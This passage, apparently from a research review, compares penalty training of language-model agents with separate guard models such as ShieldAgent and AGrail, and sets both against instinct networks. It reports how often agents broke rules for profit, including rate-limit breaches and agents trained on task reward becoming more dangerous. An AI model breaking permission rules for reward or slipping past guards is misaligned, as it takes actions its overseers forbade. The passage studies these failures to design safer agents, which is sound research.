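Profitable violations fell from 45.2 percent with task reward alone to 27.4 percent with the penalty. The untrained model had a rate of 32.3 percent, only three runs more than the penalised policy, and the same number of runs with any violation. On Allocation, the penalty therefore mostly prevented the harm that training on task reward would have done, and made the model little more cautious than it was before training.

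Safe behaviour transferred better from Allocation and a second resource task to workflows where the requirements for evidence and approval changed midway. In a small test, the penalised policy finished 15 of 16 runs without a violation, compared with 9 for the untrained model and 7 for the policy trained on task reward alone. How well trained-in safety transfers seems to depend on both the training and test tasks.

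The penalised policy broke a rule in 8.3 percent of runs even on new cases of a task it had trained on. The rule limited requests to an outside service, and a guard could enforce it by adding up past requests and blocking any call that would exceed the limit. Shen left such calls executable in order to study what agents learn. Training has the advantage over a guard when a check exists in the simulator but not in the workplace. The penalty also reduced useful work only slightly on that task. With wider permission, the penalised policy averaged 0.965, compared with 0.999 for the policy trained on task reward and 0.834 for the untrained model.

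However, later training can still weaken safety behavior that was trained into the policy. Shen's comparisons start from the untrained model or from a policy trained on task reward, so they don't show whether the learned caution survives further training without the penalty.

### How far the comparison with instinct networks goes

Like the instinct network, a guard model is a separate component that can change what the agent does. An instinct network can halve a motor command, and an adapter can blend the scores for the next word, but a guard has to pass or block a whole call because an action such as deleting a file can't be partly carried out. A guard can also return a reason for blocking a call, and the agent can then try something else without any change to its weights.

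The assumption that hazards are fixed is harder to apply to language-model agents. Grbic and Risi could treat a forbidden zone as forbidden in every task. In Shen's paired tasks, the same sequence of calls is a violation under one permission and allowed under another, so a component that memorised dangerous actions would be wrong half the time. A guard for such tasks has to read the user's request, the current rules and what the agent has already done.

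These designs aren't meta-learned either. ShieldAgent learns weights for its rules, and the adapters learn from labelled examples and human preferences, but neither has an outer loop that scores how well the component prepares an agent for a new task. AGrail's memory improves with use, but it had no earlier training across tasks in how to improve.

The experiments with ShieldAgent and AGrail also tested the guards on agents whose weights did not change. Instinct networks were meant to stay fixed while the policy keeps learning. To test that arrangement here, researchers would have to fine-tune an agent while keeping its guard fixed, and count the harmful calls the guard misses and the harmless calls it blocks. The agents of Hahm and colleagues would suit a first test because they became more capable and more dangerous in the same round of training.
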